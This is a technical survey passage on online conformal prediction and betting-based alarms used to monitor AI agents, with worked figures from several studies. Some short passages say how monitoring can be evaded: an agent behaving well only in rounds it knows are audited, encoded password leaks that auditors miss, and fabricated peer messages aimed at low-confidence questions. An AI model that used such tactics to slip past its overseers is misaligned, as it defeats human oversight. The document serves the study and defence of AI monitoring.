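Feedback can be incomplete even when nobody has chosen to limit audits. Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, study prediction sets where the true label becomes known only if the set contains it. For example, an assistant might offer a list of possible answers, from which the user picks the right one or reports that none is right. The method treats each possible threshold as an option in a bandit problem. It also uses one error to evaluate several thresholds, because if a set misses the answer, every smaller set would have missed it too.

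With 200 thresholds and 50,000 images, the method's miss rate approached the 15% target, both in stable conditions and when the scoring function changed over time. Its prediction sets were larger than those of a method that received every label.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. According to a lemma, the miss rate exceeds the target by at most the regret per round plus a remainder. But part of that remainder is, by definition, the excess itself, so the lemma alone proves little. A simpler argument from the same loss function does work. Apart from a term for the size of the set, which fades as the number of rounds grows, a miss always has a higher loss than a success. The full set never misses, so a method with low regret must rarely miss either. By this argument, however, the method moves towards the full set in the long run rather than towards the target miss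 rate. In the image experiment, one term of the regret bound would by itself allow a miss rate of about 60%.

Yang and colleagues also assume that the method always receives feedback when it makes an error. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses similar feedback for a language model that may decline to answer. Its method aims to limit the share of wrong answers among those the model gives, and the only feedback is whether the model's own response was right. A monitor, however, usually receives no feedback when it lets a bad output through.

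*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* comes closer to that situation and names safety monitoring of language models as an application. A request for a label takes the place of a prediction, so the method never learns whether a prediction was right. It requests labels at random with probability $\epsilon$. With $M$ possible thresholds and a learning rate of $\eta$, its expected regret is at most

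$$\frac{\ln M}{\eta}+\epsilon T+\frac{\eta T}{\epsilon}$$

The middle term is the reward lost to requests, which earn none, and the last term grows when requests are rare because the estimates become noisier. The recommended request rate is $T^{-1/3}$, or 4.6% for 10,000 rounds. At that rate, the bound with ten thresholds is about 1,870, or 0.19 per round. The paper proves that choosing the request rate adaptively, for example by requesting more labels for some inputs than for others, can't improve the worst case, although it may help if the data have some structure. The bound holds only against an oblivious adversary.

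The coverage guarantee counts all rounds equally, so it works poorly for rare harms. In the running example, always predicting "acceptable" would give 98% coverage.

### Reliable and unpredictable audits

These methods assume nothing about the outputs, but they do rely on assumptions about the audits, including that the verdicts are correct. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analyse what happens to the adaptive threshold rule if some reports of its errors are wrong. Suppose the monitor catches 180 of the 200 bad outputs and 5% of the reports about them are wrong, so that nine catches appear as misses and one miss as a catch. By their theorem, these errors add 8 percentage points to the bound of 10.5. In their image experiment, wrong reports made the method too cautious, and its prediction sets grew. A simple filter helps by ignoring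 any report of a miss when the threshold is so extreme that the monitor flags everything, because the monitor can't have missed anything.

Audit errors do more damage when bad outputs are rare. An auditor who labels 1% of acceptable outputs as bad would mislabel 98 if they checked all 9,800, so a third of all "bad" labels would be wrong. An auditor who doesn't recognise encoded password leaks would label them acceptable, and the bound on missed detections doesn't cover them. GPT-4o had the answer key when it audited the MATH answers, but a person who reviews an agent's actions usually has nothing comparable.

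The audits also have to be unpredictable. The agent may know the audit rate and all past audit results, but not whether the current output will be audited. If it knew that, it could behave well only in audited rounds, and the estimated number of misses would be zero regardless of the true number.

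## When does the evidence justify an alarm?

In the running example, random audits find too few bad outputs to keep the missed-detection rate near a target. The owner can still use them for a simpler check, whether the agent's overall rate of bad outputs has risen above an accepted level. Suppose the owner accepts 2% and audits a random 5% of all outputs, regardless of their scores. If 4 of the first 25 audited outputs are bad, the agent may have become worse, or the sample may include unusually many bad outputs by chance. An alarm can halt the agent's work, so the owner needs a rule that rarely raises one by chance.

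### Betting against a 2% limit

The rule is a bet of the kind Skeptic makes. The hypothesis is that each output, given everything that came before it, has a probability of at most 2% of being bad. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against this hypothesis on every labelled output:

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\,\bigl(1+\lambda\,(y_n-0.02)\bigr)$$

With $\lambda=4.08$, a bad output multiplies the capital by 5 and an acceptable one multiplies it by 0.918. If the probability of a bad output is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the probability is lower, he expects to lose. The owner raises the alarm when the capital reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance of a false alarm that the owner accepts. For $\delta=1\%$, the capital has to reach 100, which happens in these cases:

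| Bad outputs found | Alarm if they are among the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 audited outputs |
| 4 | 25 |
| 5 | 45 |
| 6 | 65 |

Four bad outputs among the first 25 are therefore just enough.

If the true rate is 10%, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of 0.1 ln 5 + 0.9 ln 0.918 = 0.084 per label. It has to reach ln 100 = 4.6, which takes roughly 55 labelled outputs. The exact average is a little higher, but below 74, because the capital usually jumps past 100. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies the same formula to a monitor whose evidence grows by 0.05 per observation and finds that it needs 92 observations. With 5% audits, collecting 55 labels costs 550 dollars and takes about 1,100 outputs, about 110 of them bad.

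### Ville's inequality

The bound on false alarms is Ville's inequality. If the hypothesis is true, then

$$\Pr\left(K_n\ge\frac1\delta\ \text{for some } n\right)\le\delta$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as he has 100. None of his bets has a positive expected gain, so his expected capital is never above 1. His capital is also never negative, so his probability of reaching 100 is at most 1%, because a higher probability would put his expected capital above 1.

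The owner can look after every output because the bound includes the words "for some $n$". An ordinary test at the 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm only for one look at a time chosen in advance, and every further look adds another chance of one. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured this effect on simulated score streams in which nothing changed. A standard z-test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after each new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams, while a betting test with a 10% false-alarm limit did so on 3%. The owner can also stop the betting test early or continue past the planned end, because the bound covers every possible stopping time.

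### What the hypothesis assumes

The argument doesn't require independent outputs. Users may react to earlier replies and the agent's risk may vary, as long as the probability of a bad output never exceeds 2% given the past. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) uses the same argument to test models of an agent's environment that give only a range for each probability. A bet is fair if its average multiplier is at most 1 for every probability in the range. For example, if a move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, a bet that multiplies the capital by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is fair, because its average multiplier is at most 0.995.

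Statisticians call such capital a test supermartingale. It belongs to a wider class called e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that are never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the user stops, under every distribution the hypothesis allows. For some hypotheses, no test supermartingale can gather evidence, but another e-process can. Kurečka and colleagues prove that the simpler bets are enough in their setting, because for every valid monitor there is a betting monitor that raises the alarm at least as early.

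The hypothesis is still a claim about probabilities, which the guarantees for arbitrary sequences did not require. Suppose exactly 200 of 10,000 outputs are bad, including the first three. The capital is then 125 after three labels and the alarm goes off, although the overall rate ends at 2%. Under the hypothesis, three bad outputs at the start have a probability of at most 8 in a million, so the owner has good reason to reject it. On an arbitrary sequence, though, a 1% chance of a false alarm may have no meaning. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) interprets a large capital as a lack of agreement between the forecasts and reality, so the alarm is still evidence against a constant forecast of 2%.

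The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the rate of bad outputs is below 2%. The bet above has a positive expected gain at any rate above 2%, but that average depends on rare sequences with unusually many bad outputs. The capital typically grows only if the rate exceeds about 5%, and at 4%, twice the limit, it tends to shrink. A more cautious bet, which doubles the capital after a bad output and multiplies it by 0.98 after an acceptable one, would need about 580 labels to detect a rate of 4%.

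Late changes are another difficulty. While the agent's rate is 2%, the capital typically shrinks by about 5% per label. If the rate rises to 10% after 1,000 labels, the gambler needs about 610 more labels just to bring the capital back to 1. One remedy is to divide the starting capital among ten gamblers who begin 1,000 labels apart. A gambler who begins when the rate rises has to turn 0.1 into 100, which takes about 82 labels. Another remedy is to adjust the stake based on past outcomes, so that the gambler risks little while there is nothing to detect.

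### Detecting harm or detecting change

A monitor that bets on labels, as in this example, is a sequential risk monitor. It responds only to an error rate above the limit. A conformal test martingale instead bets against exchangeability, for instance by betting that new scores will keep ranking unusually high among the scores so far.

Either test can raise an alarm when the other does not. An update that makes the agent's replies longer might raise all the suspicion scores without making more outputs bad. A conformal test martingale would then raise an alarm, but a risk monitor should not. If the agent instead starts to write password leaks that get ordinary scores, a risk monitor with random audits can detect the change, but the martingale may not. The martingale's advantage is that it needs only the scores and no audits.

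Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, compared the two on a system in which a language model answers questions with the help of retrieved documents. The system returns a set of possible answers, and it makes an error, called a miss, if the set omits the correct one. On simulated streams of 5,000 questions, with a 5% limit on false alarms, the tests raised alarms on these shares of the streams:

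| Change in the stream | Risk monitor | Conformal test martingale |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shift, misses stay the same (three kinds of shift) | 0.3% for each | 14%, 96%, 97% |
| Miss rate rises from 10% to 12.3% | 60% | 34% |
| Miss rate rises to 14.6% or more | 99% | 97% |

The martingale is designed to detect shifts like those in the first row, so its alarms there are not malfunctions. But an owner who cares only about misses would end up investigating harmless changes. Dubey and Huo also tested two classical change detectors, which were given the new miss rate in advance. These detected 92% to 94% of the rises to 12.3%. But their alarm thresholds were set for 5,000 questions, and on streams of 20,000 questions without harmful change they raised false alarms 19% to 27% of the time. The risk monitor's threshold doesn't depend on the length of the stream.

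In a further test with real model scores, Dubey and Huo replayed answers by the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Each run either switched to a single subject after 500 questions or didn't switch. The risk monitor raised an alarm in all 210 runs where a separate audit had found the switch harmful, and in none of the 222 runs where the switch was harmless or absent. The monitor received the correct answer after every question, which is far more feedback than the owner in the running example can get.

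### Systems that change during monitoring

Developers may update the agent many times while the gambler is betting. If the limit is 2% for every version, the hypothesis stays the same and the capital can carry over. Resetting it to 1 after each update would give every version its own 1% chance of a false alarm, and after 100 updates the chance of at least one could reach 63%.

The problem is harder if the limit depends on the version. In Dubey and Huo's system, each new version gets its own conformal threshold and a certificate that bounds its miss rate. This bound, called the allowance, is the limit the gambler bets against, and it can be much higher than the target. With a target of 10%, 100 calibration questions and a 1.25% chance that the certificate is wrong, the allowance is 17.5%. A system that missed 15% of the answers could therefore run indefinitely without justifying an alarm.

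Certificates can also be wrong by chance. If each of 100 independent certificates has a 5% chance of error, at least one is wrong with a probability of 99.4%. Dubey and Huo therefore divide one total error budget $\delta_{\text{cal}}$ among all attempts at certification, including those whose results the owner discards. With $\delta_e$ for the risk in the betting itself, they prove that

$$\Pr\left(K_n\ge\frac1{\delta_e}\ \text{for some } n\right)\le\delta_e+\delta_{\text{cal}}$$

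however many updates there are and whatever prompted them.

For this to hold, the owner has to choose the new version first, then collect fresh calibration data for it, and fix the threshold, the allowance and the stake before the next question arrives. In a simulation where the monitor set its allowance after seeing the outcome, the false-alarm rate was 15% instead of at most 5%. When a smaller model replaced the original, calibrating on the old model's scores led to a miss rate of 15.4%, compared with 8.9% after fresh calibration.

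The theorem covers the time up to the first alarm but not the recovery. Xie lists possible responses, such as recalibration, a fallback system, human review or switching off a feature, and adds that a change may mean suspending the old calibration guarantees and rebuilding them.

### When the judge changes

An alarm may also come from a change in the source of the labels. Li considers systems in which a strong language model acts as the judge. If the provider updates the judge, its verdicts may become harsher, making the monitored system appear to have become worse. To tell these cases apart, Li keeps a fixed set of 200 items with human ratings, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore one of them after every five outputs. A second gambler bets that the gap between the judge's and the human ratings has changed. The monitored system can't affect this gap, because the anchors never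 change. If the second gambler's alarm comes before the main alarm, or within a set number of outputs after it, the monitor attributes the change to the judge.

Li tested this on ratings of assistant responses. After a switch to a newer judge model, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. But there was little risk of a wrong attribution, because the new judge was more lenient and the main alarm reacts only to falling scores. In a better test, which gave the judge a stricter instruction and used a waiting period of 300 outputs, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and to the system in the other 10. The method can fail if the anchors provide evidence too slowly. In a simulation of a harsher judge with 50 anchors, one rescored after every 20 outputs, and a waiting period of 50 outputs, the monitor wrongly attributed the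 change to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

### Models that are still in training

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reverses the burden of proof for models that continue to learn while in use. Its example is a hospital assistant retrained every week on the hospital's own cases. The system withholds its answers until there is evidence that it can release some of them safely. For each of 15 possible thresholds on a confidence score, a gambler bets against the hypothesis that the answers released at that threshold fail at least as often as the limit allows, so the gambler's wealth is now evidence of safety. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose gambler has enough wealth, and by Ville's inequality an unsafe threshold is unlikely to qualify.

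This evidence takes time to collect. With 15 thresholds and a 5% risk of error, a gambler needs capital of about 490. If the limit is 2%, even the largest stake in Khosravi and Huo's betting rule increases the capital by only about 1% per acceptable answer. The system would therefore need at least 611 acceptable answers with no failures before it released anything.

The theorem allows training to change the model between rounds, but not within one. It also requires that the failure rate rise with the threshold and that drift between adjustments stay limited, so it doesn't cover arbitrary sequences. Under these conditions, the failure rate among released answers is at most the limit plus an allowance for drift and a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of released answers. This bound holds simultaneously for all rounds.

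Khosravi and Huo generated 10,300 rounds with models that they updated between batches, then extended the streams to five times their length with reshuffled copies. In 100 runs, the failure rate among released answers never exceeded the limit, and the method released at least half of its answers. But the limits were lenient, at 15% to 40%, and the reshuffling removed much of the order that real training produces. On 16 deliberately difficult orderings of existing data, the failure rate again never exceeded the limit, but in 9 of them the method released nothing, which contradicts the paper's claim that it avoids total refusal in every setting.

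The method also depends on an automatic check of each answer, such as a rule about drug dosages. An owner who had the result before release could withhold the answers that fail, so the method is mainly useful when the result comes after release. It can't control harms that the check doesn't cover.

### A threshold fixed in advance

The bets described so far test whether a system has become worse over many outputs. An owner may also want to stop a single bad output while the model is still writing it. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study monitors that score a solution after every step, or a conversation after every turn. A low score indicates unsafe output, and their simplest monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below a fixed threshold.

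Conformal risk control sets this threshold from labelled past sequences, where a sequence is a whole solution or conversation. Suppose the owner has $n$ acceptable ones, and a given threshold would raise a false alarm on $k$ of them. The method picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the target false-alarm rate. With a target of 1%, even $k=0$ satisfies the condition only if $n$ is at least 99. With exactly 99 sequences, the threshold has to be low enough to raise no alarm on any of them, and with 999 it may raise nine.

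Checking a sequence many times does not invalidate the false-alarm guarantee, because the monitor raises an alarm exactly when the lowest score in the sequence is below the threshold. Each sequence is therefore reduced to a single number. If a new acceptable sequence is exchangeable with the past ones, its chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, averaged over the calibration sets the owner might have collected. A stricter version keeps the false-alarm rate below the target for all but a small share of possible calibration sets, but requires a lower threshold.

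The fixed threshold's 1% applies to each sequence, so 9,800 acceptable sequences could produce 98 false alarms on average. With the betting alarm, 1% is the chance of even one false alarm in the whole deployment. The fixed threshold also loses its guarantee once new sequences no longer resemble the calibration data.

The same formula can limit missed detections if bad sequences replace the acceptable ones. A 1% target then requires at least 99 bad sequences. If 2% of sequences are bad, finding 99 of them takes about 4,950 audits and costs $49,500, whereas finding 99 acceptable ones takes about 101 audits.

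### Using the whole history of scores

A single threshold ignores how the scores develop. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use the whole history in a bet on each sequence. Their hypothesis is that the sequence will end in success, and their measure of evidence is the ratio

$$M_t=\frac{p(\text{scores so far}\mid\text{failure})}{p(\text{scores so far}\mid\text{success})}$$

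If these probabilities were known exactly, $M_t$ would behave like a gambler's capital, and no other e-process would have a logarithm that grows faster on average when the sequence is going to fail. The monitor could then raise an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target false-alarm rate.

In practice, e-valuator has to estimate the ratio. For each step, it trains a classifier to estimate the chance of success from the scores so far, then divides the resulting odds of failure by the odds before the first step. Suppose 90% of sequences succeed and the classifier estimates a 40% chance of success after three steps. The odds of failure have risen from 1/9 to 1.5, so $M_t$ is 13.5. That is high enough to raise an alarm if the target is 10%, which sets the threshold at 10, but not if the target is 5%, which sets it at 20.

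Ville's inequality doesn't hold for an estimated ratio, so Sadhuka and colleagues recommend a different threshold. They take successful sequences that weren't used to train the classifiers, record the highest value of $M_t$ in each, and choose a threshold that few of these values exceed. A 1% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence requires at least 299 such sequences. Like conformal risk control, the method assumes that new sequences resemble those used to set the threshold.

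On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, e-valuator caught 78% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 31%. A single threshold on the raw score, set by the same calibration method, caught 36% with a false-alarm rate of 12%. The permitted false-alarm rate was 40%, which is far too high for most monitors, and the single threshold stayed much further below it. On MATH, e-valuator also stopped failing solutions earlier.

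### Four monitors compared

Schirmer and colleagues tested the two versions of conformal calibration against e-valuator, once with the $1/\alpha$ threshold and once with the calibrated one. All four monitors received the same scores:

| Data | Source of the scores | Bad sequences caught |
|---|---|---|
| MATH problems, solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 (90% correct) and Mistral-7B (26% correct) | A Qwen model trained to grade steps | Most by e-valuator with $1/\alpha$ at low targets; its calibrated version and the stricter fixed threshold about equal |
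| Anthropic's Red Teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke harmful replies | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | Most by calibrated e-valuator; Llama Guard's scores kept detection below 80% |
| FineHarm, single replies with harmful passages | A small Qwen model trained on this dataset | Most by the fixed thresholds, close to 100% |

The false-alarm rates stayed within their targets except on Mistral's solutions, where e-valuator with the $1/\alpha$ threshold exceeded targets of 5% and 10%. Its high detection rate there came partly from exceeding those targets. Estimation error probably caused the excess false alarms, because the classifiers had few correct Mistral solutions to learn from. Sadhuka and colleagues had found similar violations with a variant of the $1/\alpha$ threshold on HotpotQA and MATH.

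On MATH, the fixed thresholds caught wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than e-valuator did. Sadhuka and colleagues had reported the opposite order on the same benchmark, but with different models and scores. The comparison may also favour the fixed thresholds because delay is measured only on the failures a monitor catches, and a monitor that also catches less obvious failures may need more steps to catch them.

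The quality of the scores had a larger effect than the choice of test. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the grading model with Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation, detection at a 30% false-alarm target fell from above 90% to around 50%.

The fixed thresholds also kept missed detections within their targets on MATH, but strict targets caused many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other language-model monitor with a guarantee on missed detections. But SSV, the method with random audits, also bounds missed detections, and Sadhuka and colleagues note that e-valuator could too if the two hypotheses were swapped.

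An alarm halfway through a sequence may still be too late. If an agent writes a password in the third sentence of a ten-sentence reply, an alarm after the fifth counts as a successful detection, but a user who reads the reply as it appears has already seen the password. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) distinguishes the share of failures that a monitor catches from the share of caught failures where the alarm comes before the failure begins. If failures tend to begin late, even alarms at random moments will often come before them, so a monitor gives useful warning only to the extent that it beats this random baseline.

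## What remains of the guarantees when conditions change?

An update to the agent or a new group of users can void the guarantee of a threshold that relies on exchangeable data. A guarantee for arbitrary sequences, such as the one Marx and colleagues prove for calibration, still holds, but it covers only the average over the whole run, so it can hold even if the monitor fails for a long period.

### Thresholds set before a change

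A filter's error rate can rise when the mix of tasks changes, even if the model and the filter stay the same. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) used a single threshold to remove doubtful claims from generated texts about inventions and landmarks. The filter met its target over the two topics together, but it was stricter than necessary on inventions and too lenient on landmarks. Suppose a false claim gets through in 4% of the texts about inventions and 16% of those about landmarks. With equal numbers of both, the error rate is 10%. If nine out of ten texts are about landmarks, it rises to 14.8%.

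An owner who knows the new mix of topics can correct for it with weighted conformal prediction, which here means giving past texts about landmarks more weight when setting the threshold. Rubashevskii and colleagues instead adjust the threshold to each prompt. This made error rates more equal across topics, but their guarantee still requires exchangeable data.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, examined a shift that such weights can't correct, because the questions stay the same and only the model's scores change. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2) and multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. For each question, the method kept every answer to which the model gave at least a certain probability. Hu and Su set this threshold on questions that the models answered alone.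 They then showed the models the same kind of question together with six fabricated messages from supposed peers, such as "I think this answer is (B)". The sets contained the correct answer this often:

| Peers' answers | Target 90% | Target 95% |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All six give the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.4% |
| Mixed | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| All six correct | 94.1% | 99.8% |

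With a 99% target, coverage didn't fall, but the sets included almost every option. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, coverage at the 90% target fell to 69.8%.

Coverage fell most on questions where the models were already unsure. When Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities, overall coverage under pressure was 76%, but in the tenth of questions that had only just cleared the threshold without pressure, it fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker can find vulnerable questions without the answer key by choosing those where the system reports the least confidence. Putting pressure on only the least confident tenth reduced coverage there from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell from 90% to 86%. An owner who watched only the overall figure could easily overlook the drop among the targeted questions.

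Hu and Su also tested a safety rule that acts on an answer if it is the only one in the prediction set and otherwise refers the question to a person. Among the questions where pressure turned the averaged models' top answer from correct to wrong, the rule acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, the figure was 71%.

### Remedies and a stress test

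Weighting did nothing, because the questions were equally common before and after, so every weight was 1. Counting the peers' messages as part of the question doesn't help either, since an attacker can change the messages after the owner has estimated the weights. The other remedies helped more:

- **A separate threshold for each model.** Gemma stayed at 90%, but Mistral fell to 74%, Llama to 72% and Qwen to 61%.
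- **A 95% target.** This halved the shortfall on the vulnerable tenth, from 43 to 21 percentage points. The safety rule then acted without a person on only 2.6% of the questions under pressure, down from 9.2%.
- **Calibration on answers given under pressure.** Coverage returned to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The safety rule acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when there was no pressure and the threshold came from the models' solo answers.

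The last remedy requires the owner to know what kind of pressure to expect. It also restores the guarantee mainly by sending nearly everything to a person.

Hu and Su propose a stress test for choosing between models. The owner shows each candidate the fabricated messages and counts how often it abandons its own correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B did so 76% of the time and Gemma 16%. Models that switched more often tended to have lower coverage under pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.89 on the two benchmarks and −0.71 on the seven tasks. Accuracy and confidence measured without peers didn't reliably predict coverage. Higher switching rates on one task also tended to go with lower coverage on another in 35 of 42 pairs of tasks. Each ranking covers only six models, though, and Hu and Su don't claim that any switching rate is safe.

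The paper reports no attack on a deployed system, and it lists online conformal methods among the remedies still to be tried. If labels kept arriving, the adaptive threshold rule would eventually bring the average back to its target.

### A bad period inside a good average

A guarantee on the average error rate can still allow a long run of consecutive errors. Suppose the target error rate is 5%, and a method makes no errors in the first 9,500 rounds and then 500 in a row. Its error rate over 10,000 rounds is exactly 5%. Liu studies a strict cap under which the error rate so far may never exceed the target. Even this cap permits the 500 consecutive errors, because after so many error-free rounds they do not push the error rate above 5%.

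*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) reveals such periods by reporting the largest gap between the error rate and the target in any window of a given length. In this example, the gap is zero over the whole run and 95 percentage points over the worst 500 rounds.

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the adaptive threshold rule with a step of 0.05 can't make 500 errors in a row. The argument that limits its total error count applies to any stretch of rounds. Each error lowers the threshold by 0.0475, so the monitor flags everything after at most 22 consecutive errors. A run of 500 would require a step of about 0.002. Steps that shrink like $n^{-0.6}$ fall to 0.004 after 10,000 rounds, which allows a run of about 260.

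Even with the larger step, a monitor with a 10% target for missed detections could miss 23 bad outputs in a row. If 2% of outputs are bad, that run of misses would span about 1,150 outputs.

### Competing with a sequence of monitors

Regret against the best single monitor can hide a bad period in the same way, because an update to the agent may change which monitor is best. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, therefore use a benchmark that may change monitors $k$ times. With hindsight, it divides the rounds into $k+1$ segments and picks the best monitor for each. The regret against it, called tracking regret, is

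$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\ell_t\;-\;\min_{\substack{i_1,\dots,i_T\\ \text{at most }k\text{ changes}}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i_t}$$

where $\bar\ell_t$ is again the method's expected loss and $\ell_{t,i}$ the loss of monitor $i$.

If the owner knows when the changes will happen, they can restart exponential weights at each change. With ten monitors and nine evenly spaced changes, this gives ten runs of 1,000 rounds, each with a regret of at most 34. The total regret is then at most 339, compared with at most 107 for a single run over 10,000 rounds.

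If the change times are unknown, ordinary exponential weights can react far too slowly. A monitor that has made 1,000 more mistakes than the leader must first make up all 1,000. The fixed-share method prevents this by redistributing a small fraction $\sigma$ of the total weight equally among the $N$ monitors after every round. If $v_{t,i}$ is monitor $i$'s share of the weight after the usual update, its probability in the next round is

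$$q_{t+1,i}=(1-\sigma)\,v_{t,i}+\frac{\sigma}{N}$$

With $\sigma=0.001$, no monitor's probability falls below 1 in 10,000. At the best step size for nine changes, a monitor at that minimum can catch up with the leader by making about 32 fewer mistakes, however bad its earlier record was.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, give a regret bound with explicit constants, which is 714 mistakes for ten monitors and nine changes at unknown times. This is higher than the 339 for known change times mainly because the changes could occur at so many different times. There are about $10^{40}$ ways to choose nine change times and a monitor for each segment, and exponential weights over all these sequences would have a regret bound of 679. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) explains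 that fixed share is equivalent to running exponential weights over all such sequences with particular starting weights. Fixed share needs to store only ten weights.

For rare bad outputs, the extra flexibility of fixed share raises the loss bound by more than it can lower it. With a loss of 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the bound on extra loss relative to the single best monitor was 322, while the fixed-share bound is about 2,140. Even if some sequence of monitors made no mistakes, the fixed-share guarantee would be worse than the total loss of 1,422 that exponential weights can guarantee in the running example. Fixed share may still do better in practice after a real change, but 10,000 rounds are too few for the bound to guarantee it.

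### How much change is too much?

The bounds rise quickly with the number of changes. For ten monitors and 10,000 rounds, they are:

| Changes | Known, evenly spaced times | Unknown times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 107 |
| 9 | 339 | 714 |
| 99 | 1,073 | 1,988 |
| 999 | 3,393 | 5,269 |

The last figure is higher than the 5,000 mistakes a monitor would make on average by tossing a coin. No method can guarantee low regret if the benchmark may change in every round. Suppose the candidates include "always allow" and "always block", and the labels are fair coin flips. Any method then makes 5,000 mistakes on average, while the best sequence makes none because it switches between the two candidates as needed. The regret per round can therefore go to zero only if the number of changes grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019)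 gives the general rate for $S$ segments as $\sqrt{ST\log(NT/S)}$.

Counting changes overstates gradual drift. If the best mixture of two monitors moves from all weight on the first to all weight on the second by one percentage point per round, that counts as 100 changes, although the total movement is the same as in one sudden switch. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead add up the weight that shifts between monitors in each round, so their bound is the same for the gradual and the sudden switch. Regret against a benchmark that can move freely is called dynamic regret, and its bound depends on how far the benchmark moves.

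### Guarantees for every stretch of rounds

Tracking regret still adds up over the whole run, so it doesn't ensure good performance in a short period. Interval regret is the largest regret in any stretch of $k$ consecutive rounds, measured against the best monitor for that stretch. *Online Learning* (2019) points out that a single bound for stretches of every length must be at least of order $\sqrt T$, which is meaningless for stretches of about that length. With 10,000 rounds, a bound of 107 would permit a mistake in every round of a 100-round stretch.

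Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, give a regret bound that is smaller for shorter stretches of rounds. They run many copies of a low-regret method, each on its own block of 1, 2, 4, 8 or more rounds, and favour the copies that have done well recently. A copy that starts after an update is not influenced by earlier rounds. At most 14 copies are active in any of the first 10,000 rounds. Any stretch of $k$ rounds can be divided into blocks whose lengths shrink quickly towards both ends, so the regret over the stretch is of order $\sqrt k$, up to logarithmic factors. However, the constants are large. For a stretch that ends in round $s$, one term of the bound is $40\log(s+1)\sqrt k$, which exceeds 8,000 for a stretch of 500 rounds ending near round 10,000.

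An owner who cares about stretches of one particular length can get a much better bound from fixed share. By a result of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, fixed share tuned for stretches of up to 500 rounds makes at most 49 more mistakes, on average over its random draws, than the best monitor in any such stretch. Fixed share therefore can't be expected to err in all 500 rounds unless all ten monitors do badly in that stretch. But a typical stretch of 500 rounds contains only ten bad outputs, so always allowing would make ten mistakes, fewer than the 49 extra mistakes the bound permits.

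Daniely and colleagues also prove that no method can have a comparable guarantee if it learns only the loss of the monitor it followed. Another monitor may become the best for a short time, and the method can detect this only by trying that monitor often, which adds loss when nothing has changed. An owner who runs all ten monitors on every audited output avoids this problem, because one label is enough to calculate every monitor's loss.

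### Conformal methods that adjust to the speed of change

Angelopoulos and colleagues leave open how the step size of the adaptive threshold rule should depend on the amount of shift. El Halabi and Brandt derive a guideline from a model in which the environment changes at random but in a statistically stable way. Their bound is lowest at a step of $\sqrt{2m}$, where $m$ is the amount the ideal nominal error level typically moves before a label arrives. The step would be 0.02 for $m = 0.0002$ and 0.2 for $m = 0.02$, but the owner rarely knows $m$.

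Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, avoid choosing a single step size by treating several as competing experts. In the version given in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), the method takes a weighted average of the experts' nominal error levels, with more weight on experts whose past loss is low. It also redistributes some weight among the experts, as the fixed-share algorithm does, so a large step size can regain influence after a change.

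These copies all run from the first round to the last. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* starts a new copy in each round and gives it a limited lifetime, so some copies have seen only recent data. The method's regret is of order $\sqrt k$, up to logarithmic factors, on stretches of every length $k$ at once, whereas the method of Gibbs and Candès achieves this for one length fixed in advance. In tests on time series and on images whose distribution shifted, the new method kept coverage in short windows closer to the target than earlier methods did, and its prediction sets were smaller.

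### Labels that arrive late

All these methods need recent labels, but an audit takes time. Gibbs and Candès named late labels as an open problem in 2021. Suppose the verdict on an output arrives after the monitor has made 500 decisions, counting the one on that output. The monitor then makes its first 500 decisions, about ten of them on bad outputs, without any correction. After an update to the agent, it makes another 500 before it receives a verdict on any of the new version's outputs.

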